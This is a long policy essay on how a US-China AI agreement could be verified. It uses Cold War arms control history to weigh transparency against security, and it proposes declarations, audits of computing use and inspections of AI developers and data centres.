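Some militaries publish procurement documents that outsiders can read. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the Chinese military published over three years. They show it acquiring advanced American chips, as well as AI models that were distilled from American ones or trained on American computing. The evidence of distillation is unusual, because almost nothing else that outsiders can collect shows how a model was made. But a military can stop publishing revealing tenders if it knows that foreigners read them.

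Hiring may also reveal a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. Today a group of well-known researchers might stop publishing, or leave a company without any visible new employer. Washington would probably learn more from such signs than Beijing would. Chinese laboratories still publish a lot about their methods, so a sudden silence would stand out, while the leading American laboratories have published little about theirs for years, for commercial reasons. Of the eight verification proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only two include monitoring researchers' employment, while six include satellites.

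Spies and hackers can in principle learn anything that a company's own staff know, including which data went into a model and how a grader scored it. Closed weights give a rival more reason to send them. Lohn (2026), testifying to a congressional commission, said China's motives for stealing AI had until recently been limited. Anthropic's Mythos changed this because outsiders could not try the model, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. An open-weight developer is a less tempting target in this respect. American data centres are not well protected. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers a report that mentions one attack in which intruders reportedly took intellectual property from a leading company's AI data centre.

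Such intelligence makes poor evidence in a dispute. A government that produced a stolen training log would reveal its source, and the accused could call the log a forgery. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an essay published by the CIA, predicts that AI will fill the world with disinformation and make human sources more important. That may be right for a government's private judgement, but the disinformation will also make stolen documents easier to dismiss.

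An agreement could not protect hacking as the 1972 agreements protected satellites. A satellite photographs a silo without taking anything, but an intruder who can read a training log can usually copy weights or code too, and the victim cannot tell which was the aim. Both countries should want their laboratories to encrypt everything and keep intruders out. A ban on deliberate concealment could sensibly cover hidden cooling equipment, false roofs and buried power lines, but not encrypted networks, even though encryption hides far more of what a verifier wants to know. There would be no good way to resolve a dispute like the earlier one over encrypted missile telemetry.

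### Buildings are not training runs

Satellites and chip records are mainly useful for checking whether a country's declaration is complete. They are almost useless for checking promises about data or methods. For example, a data centre looks the same from orbit whether a model is being trained on virus protocols or harmless text.

An outsider can estimate roughly the most computation a site could have used for training. At the speed assumed above, the 81,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger could do about 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. The outsider cannot tell whether the site used them for one large training run, a thousand small experiments or only answering customers' questions. Epoch AI says it often cannot tell who is using a site's chips either, because the rental agreements are secret.

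An agreement could avoid some of these problems by regulating the buildings themselves, as the ABM Treaty did with radars. If both countries had to declare every data centre above 10 megawatts, an undeclared one would be a violation whatever it was used for, and a photograph might be enough to start a complaint. The agreement could count Amazon's fanless buildings by type, as SALT II did with missiles. The dispute would then be about whether a particular building was a data centre, which a visit could settle.

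### Who sees more?

Both countries can photograph each other from space. China has its own optical, radar and infrared satellites, and China in Space's *China's Space Enterprises Quietly Lead in-Space AI Compute Capabilities* names several of them. American spy satellites may well be better, but even commercial images are good enough to count the fans on a 40-megawatt building.

Beijing can learn more from published records than Washington can. American companies announce their sites to investors, local newspapers write about them, and local governments post permits online that list every backup generator. Epoch AI publishes a free list of 99 AI data centres, most of them American, with the power and estimated chips of each. It estimates that the list covers only 46% of the world's AI computing, with a range of 30% to 79%. China publishes less, although a local government's notice helped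 date one of the Horinger buildings.

Washington knows more about chips because most chipmakers and makers of chipmaking equipment are in America or allied countries. It also benefits from China's less efficient hardware. Colossus 2 uses about 0.84 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, and Horinger uses about 2.1. The forbidden run would need about 25 megawatts on the American site's chips and about 60 on Huawei's, plus cooling. The higher power use would make a secret Chinese project easier to see, unless it used smuggled Nvidia chips. It is unclear how much the American government has used these advantages. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses only the hope that the government secretly holds a credible estimate of China's total.

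The two governments would also be looking for different things. A Chinese programme that wanted to break a compute limit would have few enormous sites in which to hide a run, so it might have to hide a building or a stock of chips. An American programme could break the limit by using about 2% of Colossus 2 for 100 days. Beijing would know the site's address and power supply and have a recent photograph of it, but none of these would reveal the run.

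## How did arms control deal with rivals who were unequally secretive?

A photograph of a data centre does not show what its chips are computing, so a government that wants to know has to ask its rival for access. Cold War negotiators had the same problem with missile factories and nuclear test sites. Access mattered more to the United States, because the Soviet Union was far more secretive about its military, economy and politics.

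### How much transparency is enough, and how much is too much?

Arms races are expensive, and agreeing to limit arms could often save both sides money without making either less safe. Yet such agreements are uncommon. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states refuse unrestricted inspections because inspectors would see more than they need to verify compliance. Someone who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. The rarity of arms control is usually explained by each side's fear that the other will cheat in secret. In their account, a state could remove this fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked, but doing so would expose it to attack.

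Their model has two states. The host could secretly build a weapon, and the monitor offers it concessions not to. In simplified form, which ignores the discount on future payoffs, the monitor can deter cheating if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a period of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects work that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the agreement creates by avoiding an arms race, so it is the most the monitor can offer. G is what the host gains from having the weapon rather than being caught, and k is the cost of the work. The left side is what the host expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

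With invented values of λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 60 and k = 1, τ has to be at least 0.44. If the weapon is worth more, say G = 100, τ has to be at least 0.89. When satellites and spies can already detect cheating that reliably, the two states can reach an agreement without inspections. Otherwise the host has to give the monitor more access. Above some maximum, though, the monitor learns so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement. In the first example, any level of access between 0.44 and 0.6 will work if the maximum is 0.6, but no level will work if it is 0.3.

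In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could make the inspections as thorough as necessary. An appendix extends the model to two states that can both arm and both be inspected. A severe trade-off between transparency and security for either state is then enough to prevent an agreement, so a secretive state can block terms that its more open rival would accept.

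### The evidence and the rival explanations

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it hoped to restart them later. It still kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted to search palaces where he lived. The United States was trying to bring down his regime, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Many American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

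The theory also explains why the great powers limited battleships between the world wars but not aircraft or armies. Spies could count battleships in the shipyards, while limits on aircraft and armies would have needed inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

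These cases fit the theory well, but Coe and Vaynman chose them and measured the trade-off by what officials believed about it. The theory predicts that arms control will fail while officials fear inspection and succeed once they stop, which is informative only when something else explains why the fear faded.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that the main obstacle is instead that hostile states break their promises and Washington is reluctant to respond because it wants to protect the negotiations. This challenges the model's assumption that detection leads to punishment. If it doesn't, better inspections achieve little. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, are less troubled by cheating. They point out that Soviet violations of two earlier treaties did not prevent the missile treaty of 1987. A sceptic could reply that signing a new treaty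 despite those violations is an example of the reluctance to respond that the Institute describes.

John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that states also negotiate to gain an advantage. Coe and Vaynman answer that a state that wants superiority should still prefer to get it through a deal, because a deal is cheaper than a race. That seems right if both sides expect the same outcome from a race. If each expects to win, as the leading AI powers may well do, there may be no terms that both prefer to racing.

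### Open Skies: the same terms for both sides

On 21 July 1955, at a summit in Geneva, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange blueprints of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. The idea came from a panel of American advisers. According to *Open Skies*, a history of the proposal, the panel thought Moscow's willingness to accept intrusive inspection would be a good test of whether it was serious about disarmament.

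Nikita Khrushchev gave his answer at the buffet that evening. The American record, Bohlen's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955), describes it as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said the flights would only let each side's intelligence services confirm the fragments they already had, and would leave both sides' weapons as they were. Eisenhower told Marshal Zhukov that Zhukov would have given a great many roubles for good aerial photographs of the enemy during the war. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed, but said this was true in wartime.

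The equal terms of Open Skies would have had unequal effects. The Stimson Center explains that American officials expected to gain more than they lost from mutual transparency because the Soviet Union was a closed society. Soviet officials could already learn a great deal from American newspapers, maps and congressional hearings. Secrecy also hid Soviet weakness, since the country had far fewer long-range bombers than many Americans feared. Eisenhower was offering no limit on American weapons in return, so in the model's terms, the host would have had to accept the harm from inspection while S was close to zero. The panel's test was a poor one because a Soviet government with entirely peaceful intentions would have had good reason to fail it.

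Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was more open in every respect. In 1951 the CIA studied what each side would learn from mutual inspections. It expected the United States to learn more about general conditions, such as the economy and the quality of weapons and training. But it thought the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of American atomic research, about which it had limited intelligence.

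President George H. W. Bush revived the Open Skies proposal for mutual surveillance flights in 1989, and it became a treaty in 1992. By then satellites had photographed most of what the aircraft would see, and Mikhail Gorbachev had made Soviet society much less secretive, so Moscow had less to lose.

### Three inspections or seven?

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in 1958. Distant instruments could detect explosions in the atmosphere, but they could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Western governments wanted the right to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Soviet negotiators accepted that visits could help, but argued that compulsory ones would be a cover for espionage. In 1959, however, the Soviet Union agreed to inspections in Antarctica, where they threatened no Soviet military secrets.

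By early 1963 Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to tolerate, and Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that neither came from seismologists. Some invented figures show how little the science could settle. Suppose there are 100 ambiguous tremors a year, five of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three visits have a 14% chance of finding at least one test, and seven have a 31% chance. Inspectors would choose better than at random, but a determined opponent of the treaty could still call either number inadequate, and someone who thought any real risk of exposure would deter Moscow could accept either.

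Opponents of a ban also argued, correctly, that a bomb set off inside a large enough cavern produces a much weaker tremor. But nobody knew how practical it would be to dig such a cavern, hide the work and contain the explosion. Daley describes how opponents emphasised the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters emphasised the difficulties.

In August 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where they thought they could detect violations from outside each other's territory. It did not ban underground tests, so both superpowers moved their testing underground. An AI agreement that limited only released models could similarly lead developers to move dangerous work into unreleased ones.

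### What changed before the INF Treaty?

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the best evidence that secretive rivals can accept intrusive inspection. It banned all land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846. Moscow accepted the larger cut partly because American Pershing II missiles in Europe could threaten its leaders with only a few minutes' warning. Because neither side could keep any banned missiles, finding a single one would have proved a violation, whereas under a ceiling inspectors would have had to count them.

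The missiles were on mobile launchers, so satellites could not track them. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", and the Soviet Union refused. Coe and Vaynman report that the United States sometimes made such proposals during the Cold War expecting a refusal, so that it could claim the moral high ground without opening its own sites.

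After Gorbachev came to power in 1985, Soviet leaders reconsidered how much inspections would harm them. Oleg Grinevsky, a security adviser, told the Politburo in August 1986 that inspections of conventional forces in Europe would be useful because Moscow would learn about American forces too. Marshal Akhromeyev, the head of the General Staff, objected that foreigners would see "all that shame", meaning how disorganised the Soviet divisions were. The political leaders overruled him, having concluded that much of the secrecy protected the military from embarrassment rather than the country from attack.

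As an agreement with the Soviet Union became more likely, American officials grew more worried about protecting their own secrets, including stealth technology and advanced radar. The CIA suggested dropping on-site inspections altogether. Officials nicknamed the earlier American position the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into the factory that made the breakfast cereal. By 1987 Soviet negotiators were offering access inside missile plants, while the Americans asked only to watch the gates. Some of the Soviet offers were probably bluffs, but the United States, although the more open country, evidently had many secrets it wanted to protect once inspection became a real prospect.

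One Soviet plant made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, whose first stages were identical. To tell them apart without opening the canisters, American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the plant's exit that measured the second stage, where the missiles differed. Inspectors learned which missile was leaving and almost nothing else about it. Soviet officials later complained that the scanner's images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

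The scanner explains the American change of position better than the Soviet one, because Moscow was already offering wider access than the scanner required. Vaynman argues that when a rival's domestic politics become unstable, its intentions become less certain, and a deal that had seemed hopeless may be worth trying if it includes strict monitoring. Washington was unsure what to make of Gorbachev, and Gorbachev's advisers were studying how badly the Iran-Contra scandal and the 1986 elections had weakened Reagan. The two explanations fit together quite well, since politics made both sides willing to attempt a deal and the scanner reduced the danger of doing so.

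### Unequal duties under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allowed the five states that already had nuclear weapons to keep them and did not require those states to accept inspections. All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear materials.

Many states accepted the lower status because inspection did them fairly little harm. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, stress that nuclear technology has few uses and is usually separate from other industries. An inspector in a power station learns almost nothing about the host's army or air force. West German officials did fear that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal industrial secrets. But they also saw that inspections would reassure Soviet leaders that West Germany was not building a bomb, and so give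 them less reason to attack.

In return, the treaty promised members without nuclear weapons access to civilian nuclear technology and committed the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Inspections also assured these members that their neighbours were not arming. Some joined under pressure from the superpowers.

Resentment of the Non-Proliferation Treaty has mostly concerned the nuclear powers' promise to disarm. India never joined and has long called the treaty discriminatory. Brazil has refused to accept more intrusive inspections until the nuclear powers make progress on disarmament. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which none of the nuclear powers has signed. States can apparently live with unequal inspection for decades, but they become less willing to accept more of it when they think the other side has not done what it promised in return.

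Inspection can be strong even when duties are unequal. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored the verification in 31 agreements on a scale of 0 to 100. The three highest scores, from 54 to 59, went to the INF Treaty and two other treaties between Washington and Moscow. The paper attributes the strongest verification to political symmetry, meaning that both sides had equal reason and ability to demand it. But the fourth highest score, 49, went to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which inspectors monitored only Iran. Iran received relief from sanctions instead of inspection rights of its own.

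China and the United States could not copy the Non-Proliferation Treaty directly, because neither can make the other accept a lower status. They could still trade different kinds of concessions, as Iran and its negotiating partners did.

### When the inspector could take the weapon home

The trade-off is harsher for a closed AI laboratory than it was for a missile factory. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be riskier when other secrets are kept in the same place as the thing being inspected, and with secret weights, the thing being inspected is the secret. A Soviet inspector who saw an American missile could not take it home, but an inspector who copied a model's weights would have the model and could use it immediately, without any war. The laboratory would lose much of its lead, and no later penalty would restore it.

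For this reason, how much an inspector learns may matter less than whether the weights can be copied and taken away. A government might safely allow thorough tests on a sealed machine but be unable to risk even a brief visit by someone with access to the files. Like the X-ray scanner, recomputation in a shared facility and zero-knowledge proofs are meant to answer one agreed question and reveal nothing else.

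Even narrow answers can reveal sensitive information. Daley warns that a series of routine compliance reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. Daley expects a vicious circle, in which fear of spying leads the host to restrict access, the restrictions leave doubts, and opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand more access. That could happen, but in the INF talks the American side reduced its demands once it considered the drawbacks they would have at home.

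Once a developer has published a model's weights, letting others inspect them gives up no further secrecy. The trade-off therefore almost disappears for promises that testers can check on the weights alone, such as a ceiling on what a released model can do, and the theory implies that agreement on these should be fairly easy. The trade-off remains for everything the developer has not published.

Each side would find a different inspection threatening. If China proposed that each country's experts examine the weights of the other's best released models, Moonshot would lose almost nothing, while Anthropic or OpenAI might lose a great deal. This would reverse the roles in Open Skies, and Washington would have as good a reason to refuse as Khrushchev did. If Washington proposed that inspectors freely question staff and read each company's correspondence with its government, Beijing would probably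 call it espionage. American companies would dislike this too, but courts, reporters and congressional committees already expose some of their dealings.

Iraq's experience suggests caution in interpreting a refusal to admit inspectors. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make refusing to cooperate a violation in itself, so that a cheat could not simply keep inspectors out. But a Chinese laboratory might turn inspectors away because it was using smuggled chips, or because it was doing work for the army that the agreement allowed. An American laboratory might do so because it feared theft. Either could be keeping every promise it had made about training, yet its rival could easily conclude that it was cheating.

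### Where the comparison breaks down

Private companies own most of the secrets in AI. Coe and Vaynman expected inspection to be less risky at civilian sites because those sites usually play no part in national security. This reasoning doesn't apply to leading AI laboratories, which are civilian companies whose main product may also be a strategic asset. They also keep secrets from one another, and a leak that made little difference to the balance between China and the United States could still ruin a company if it helped a domestic competitor.

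The Politburo could overrule a marshal, but an American president who wanted foreign inspectors inside OpenAI or Google would probably need a law and might have to compensate the companies. Daley adds that cloud providers and chipmakers, each with its own secrets and incentives, would carry out much of any agreement. Vaynman and Volpe report a similar concern in the negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention, where chemical companies pressed for limits on inspection to protect their trade secrets. But inspectors could at least examine chemical plants without asking to see a company's most valuable possession.

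AI is also harder to separate from civilian use than missiles are. Across 24 military technologies, Vaynman and Volpe found that agreements almost never emerged when civilian and military versions looked alike and the technology was in use everywhere. They call this the "dead zone" and place cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology in it. Frontier models seem to belong there too, since the same model can write office software or plan a cyberattack. The clusters that train them are easier cases because they are large, expensive and few, so Daley places large-scale computing somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology.

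The superpowers of the 1980s could also accept equal limits because each could already destroy the other. A government that believes a lead in AI could become permanent has much less reason to accept a limit while it is ahead, with or without inspection.

Finally, Washington could have become more open about its missiles during the Cold War without arming anyone else. Publishing a model's weights lets a rival government inspect the model, but it also lets criminals and every other government use it. A closed laboratory that published its weights to match an open-weight developer's transparency would therefore also spread the capability that an agreement may be meant to contain.

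## What did declarations and challenge inspections achieve, and could they work for AI?

Most arms control agreements begin with a declaration, which inspectors test for correctness and completeness. South Africa, North Korea, Iraq and Syria all made declarations between 1991 and 2013, some much more honest than others.

### Four declarations

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and declared its nuclear material that autumn. It had built six atomic bombs and dismantled them before joining, which President F. W. de Klerk disclosed only in March 1993. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then had to judge whether all the uranium made for bombs was in the declared stock. South Africa had destroyed its weapon designs but kept the operating records of its enrichment plant, which separated natural uranium into a small, concentrated product and a great deal of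 waste. The process destroys no uranium, so a plant that takes in an amount F should yield a product of

P = F × (x_F − x_W) / (x_P − x_W)

where x_F, x_W and x_P are the shares of uranium-235, the kind needed for bombs, in the natural uranium, the waste and the product. A tonne of natural uranium (0.711%) gives 4.6 kilograms of 90% product if the waste contains 0.30%, and 4.0 kilograms if it contains 0.35%. Over 300 tonnes, an invented total, this small difference comes to about 170 kilograms, enough for three South African bombs. Inspectors therefore had to check the waste as well as the paperwork. They also interviewed staff and could visit any site within reason. They found no sign that anything was missing.

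North Korea declared in May 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant and dated the traces. Plutonium-241 turns into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.3 years, and separation removes the americium, so the ratio R of americium to the remaining plutonium-241 gives the time since separation:

t ≈ 20.6 × ln(1 + R) years

A ratio of 0.05 means the plutonium was separated about one year earlier, and 0.10 means about two years. The traces had several ages, so North Korea had separated plutonium more than once. The test proved the declaration false within months, but it could not show how much plutonium was missing.

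Iraq's declarations of 1991 left out its biological weapons and most of its nuclear programme. Inspectors exposed the biological work partly through suppliers' records, which showed that Iraq had imported some 40 tonnes of growth medium for bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq had also destroyed many weapons in secret, mostly without keeping records. In December 2002 it declared, in about 12,000 pages, that it had no banned weapons left, but it could not prove this, and the US government did not believe it. After the invasion, American searchers found only old, leftover munitions.

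Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared 26 locations. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) confirmed the destruction of every declared chemical and production facility. They also compared Syria's declaration with samples, documents and interviews, and from 2014 raised 26 problems with it. By January 2026 they had resolved only seven, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Several of the unresolved problems involved large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared.

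The weapons themselves turned up only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The new government let inspectors in, and information they gathered pointed to more than 100 further locations. In May 2026 they found undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used in the 2013 Ghouta attack (UN Geneva, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* (Abdulghany) reports over 70 rockets and bombs, along with ingredients for sarin. By October Syria had handed over about 100,000 documents (Jeles, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program*, 2026), but investigators may never learn the programme's full extent (Army Times, *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition*, 2026).

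Inspectors caught all three false declarations by comparing them with evidence that the host had not thought to falsify or could not falsify. But they needed a cooperative government to find out what the declarations had left out. Inspectors in Syria knew for over a decade that its declaration was unreliable and still could not find the missing bombs. Even an honest government needed records to prove that its declaration was true. South Africa had those records, but Iraq had destroyed much of the evidence that might have cleared it.

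The same problem could arise with a deleted AI model. Inspectors can weigh the uranium from a dismantled bomb, but nobody can prove that no copy of a file survives. A developer that deleted a forbidden model before an agreement began would do better to declare it and keep the training records than to say nothing.

### New START's running inventory

New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and relied on declarations that both sides kept up to date. Twice a year they exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bombers, with locations and identification numbers, and they notified each other of movements and other changes in between. The treaty also allowed 18 inspections a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses*.

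Under New START, an inspector at a missile base received the declared number of warheads on each missile, picked one missile, and counted the objects on top, which were covered to hide the warheads' design. The host did not have to show every missile, but it did not know beforehand which one the inspector would choose, so it risked exposure if it loaded any of them with more warheads than declared. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes deterring this as a purpose of the inspections.

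Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In early 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending data, and the United States did the same. American intelligence could still judge that Russia had not gone far above the limits, but it could no longer determine whether Russia had exceeded them slightly. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes the State Department's 2024 assessment that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number". Years of earlier data exchanges probably made even that estimate possible, because analysts knew what Russia had when the data stopped.

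New START expired on 5 February 2026. The United States never formally answered Vladimir Putin's offer to keep to the treaty's central limits for another year. Six days after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the United States was still not negotiating with either Russia or China (Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026).

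An AI inventory would go out of date much faster than a missile inventory. Missiles stay in service for decades, but a developer could complete a 100-day training run between two half-yearly exchanges. An AI agreement would therefore have to require notice of each large run when it starts. After a three-month suspension, older data could be of little use in working out what had happened in the meantime.

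### How a challenge inspection works

Declarations mainly lead inspectors to declared places. The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets any member demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The rules are in the convention's *Article IX* and an annex reproduced in Tucker's *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2002).

| Time | Step |
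|---|---|
| Request | The accusing state names the country, the point of entry, the suspected violation and the evidence for it |
| Within 12 hours of the request | The OPCW's Executive Council may stop the inspection |
| At least 12 hours before inspectors arrive in the country | The host learns which site they want to see |
| 12 hours after arrival | The host must have started recording vehicles that leave the site |
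| 36 hours after arrival | Inspectors reach the site's perimeter and start watching the exits |
| 108 hours after arrival | The host must let them in |
| Next 84 hours | The inspection, unless the host agrees to extend it |

An inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Council's members (31 of 41) find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The accuser and the accused cannot vote, and an absence has the same effect as a vote to proceed. Even a country with many friends could therefore seldom block an inspection. Neither country's nationals can serve on the inspection team, but the accuser may send an observer if the host agrees.

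Inside the perimeter, the host and the inspectors negotiate what the inspectors can see under the rules of managed access. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether a listed substance is present. It may also let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of opening all of them. If the host hides something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that what it hid is not a violation. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

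Britain tried these rules at its own government sites and concluded that every building, however sensitive, could allow inspectors some form of access. But inspectors may not search people or private cars leaving the site, and dozens of vehicles left at a shift change during one trial at a chemical plant. Tucker's workshop noted that a violator could remove documents this way.

### Why has nobody requested one?

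There is no public record of any state requesting a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. By contrast, the OPCW had carried out more than 5,500 routine inspections up to June 2014, according to the American Chemical Society. The threat of a challenge may have kept some members honest, which would leave little reason to request one. But it did not deter Assad's government, which hid weapons for the whole 11 years in which any other member could have demanded an inspection.

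Political cost explains more. A request is a public accusation, and Tucker lists the fear of a retaliatory request and the need to protect intelligence sources among the reasons for holding back. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations without requesting an inspection. A failed search also hurts the accuser. Suppose it gains B if inspectors find a violation and loses C if they do not. If p is the chance that the site holds a violation, and d is the chance that inspectors would then find it, a request makes sense only if

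p × d × B > (1 − p × d) × C

If B and C are equal, p × d has to exceed one half. A government that is 80% sure of a violation, but expects the host to remove the evidence in time half the time, should then not request an inspection, because p × d is only 0.4. The convention's five days of warning give the host time to remove evidence, which makes states less willing to request inspections.

After the chemical attack on Douma in April 2018, the United States and its allies bombed three Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. That would have been a better first step legally, but it might not have resolved much. Inspectors had visited one of the targets in 2017 and found no violation, but the United States still bombed it.

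In February 1993 the IAEA asked North Korea for a special inspection, its closest equivalent to a challenge inspection, of two undeclared sites that seemed to hold waste from plutonium production. The IAEA based its request on American satellite photographs and samples that contradicted North Korea's declaration. North Korea called the sites military, refused, and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It later suspended its withdrawal, but inspectors never got into the two sites. In 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed the best remaining evidence of how much plutonium it had made. But the request had forced it to refuse in public, which helped bring the matter before the UN Security Council.

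Short-notice inspections work better when they are routine. After Iraq and North Korea, the IAEA began asking states to accept "complementary access". A rule of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes this as a check, under managed access, that declarations are complete and accurate. Inspectors use it regularly and don't need an accusation to do so. Similarly, a 1986 agreement among European states, the United States and Canada obliged each member to accept up to three short-notice inspections of military activities a year. American officers made the first visit to a Soviet exercise in August 1987, while the two countries were still negotiating the INF Treaty.

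### Strong rules and used rules

Comparisons between treaties are also of limited use, because states may not use the rights a treaty gives them. Wan and colleagues scored 31 agreements from the Alva Myrdal Centre's database on six features: the number of verification mechanisms, the depth of access, who inspects, whether inspections are automatic, the provisions on national technical means, and how many stages of a weapon's life the treaty covers. They gave the most weight to the first two.

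Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system, scored 19. The Open Skies treaty scored 36, above the average for treaties on more dangerous weapons. Wan and colleagues attribute both these exceptions and the highest scores to politics. For AI, they consider reporting duties and inspections triggered by specific events more feasible than deep access to systems or training data.

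The scores measure what treaties provide for rather than what they achieve. New START has the second-highest score, 57, although nobody carried out an inspection during its last six years. The Antarctic Treaty scores only 17, although it lets observers enter any station at any time, and they often do. Its low score partly reflects the small number of mechanisms it needs. Depth and automatic access seem valuable, as Wan and colleagues conclude, but an AI agreement with a few rights that are used often might work better than one with a higher score.

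### What would an AI developer declare?

An AI declaration would have to turn broad goals into what Shih and colleagues call concrete, checkable claims. Four linked lists would cover most training commitments.

| List | Contents | What could reveal an omission |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Every model above an agreed size, released or not, with its date, parent model and a hash of its weights | Resemblance between models that the developer declared as unrelated |
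| Training runs | Start, end, place, chip-hours, and hashes of the code and data | Chip-hours or electricity that no listed run accounts for |
| Data centres | Location, owner, power supply and network layout of every site above 10 megawatts | Satellite images, followed by a visit |
| Chips | Serial numbers, purchases, transfers and disposals | Sellers' records and a count on the site |

The developer would give the other side totals and hashes, and later open whichever entries the inspectors picked, much as New START inspectors picked one missile to inspect. Cloud companies should make separate declarations. If a laboratory declares 40 million chip-hours at a rented site and the site's owner declares 55 million, one of them has to explain the difference. They could agree to lie, but their figures would also have to match the electricity bills, maintenance records and chipmakers' sales figures.

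Accounting for a site's computing is the AI version of South Africa's uranium balance. It has the same weakness, because a small percentage error at a very large site can hide a forbidden run. It could expose a large diversion of computing, but recomputation or other checks would have to catch smaller ones.

The first declaration would be the hardest, because developers have not kept records for this purpose and some will make honest mistakes. An agreement could allow corrections without penalty for the first six months and treat only later omissions as possible violations. Otherwise, a company that discovered a forgotten project would have a reason to conceal it. If inspectors then found the project, they would be less likely to believe the company's true statements, as happened with Iraq.

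### Checking the open side's list

Inspectors can check an open-weight developer's model list against its published weights without a visit. Each published file should match a hash on the list and contain the declared number of weights. If the declared parent model is also public, an ancestry test should confirm the relationship.

The tests can sometimes reveal a model that nobody has published. Suppose a developer declares that it trained two open models separately from random starting weights, but their hidden units match far more closely than chance would explain. Either one model came from the other or both came from a third. If the dates and training records rule out the first explanation, the declaration is missing a model. Like the plutonium traces in North Korea, the resemblance would reveal an omission without showing exactly what was missing.

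The test needs at least two related models, so it would not work on a hidden model with no published relatives. Inspectors would have to run the comparisons for a closed developer on its premises. They could also choose a random server from those answering customers and use a program that both sides had examined to check that the server's weights matched the declared hash.

### What would inspectors find at a data centre?

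Wasil and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors compare chip identifiers with the declared inventory, check the site's total computing power, and look for tampering. They also propose short-notice challenge inspections modelled on the OPCW's. The amount of warning inspectors can safely give the host depends on whether they are looking for machines or files.

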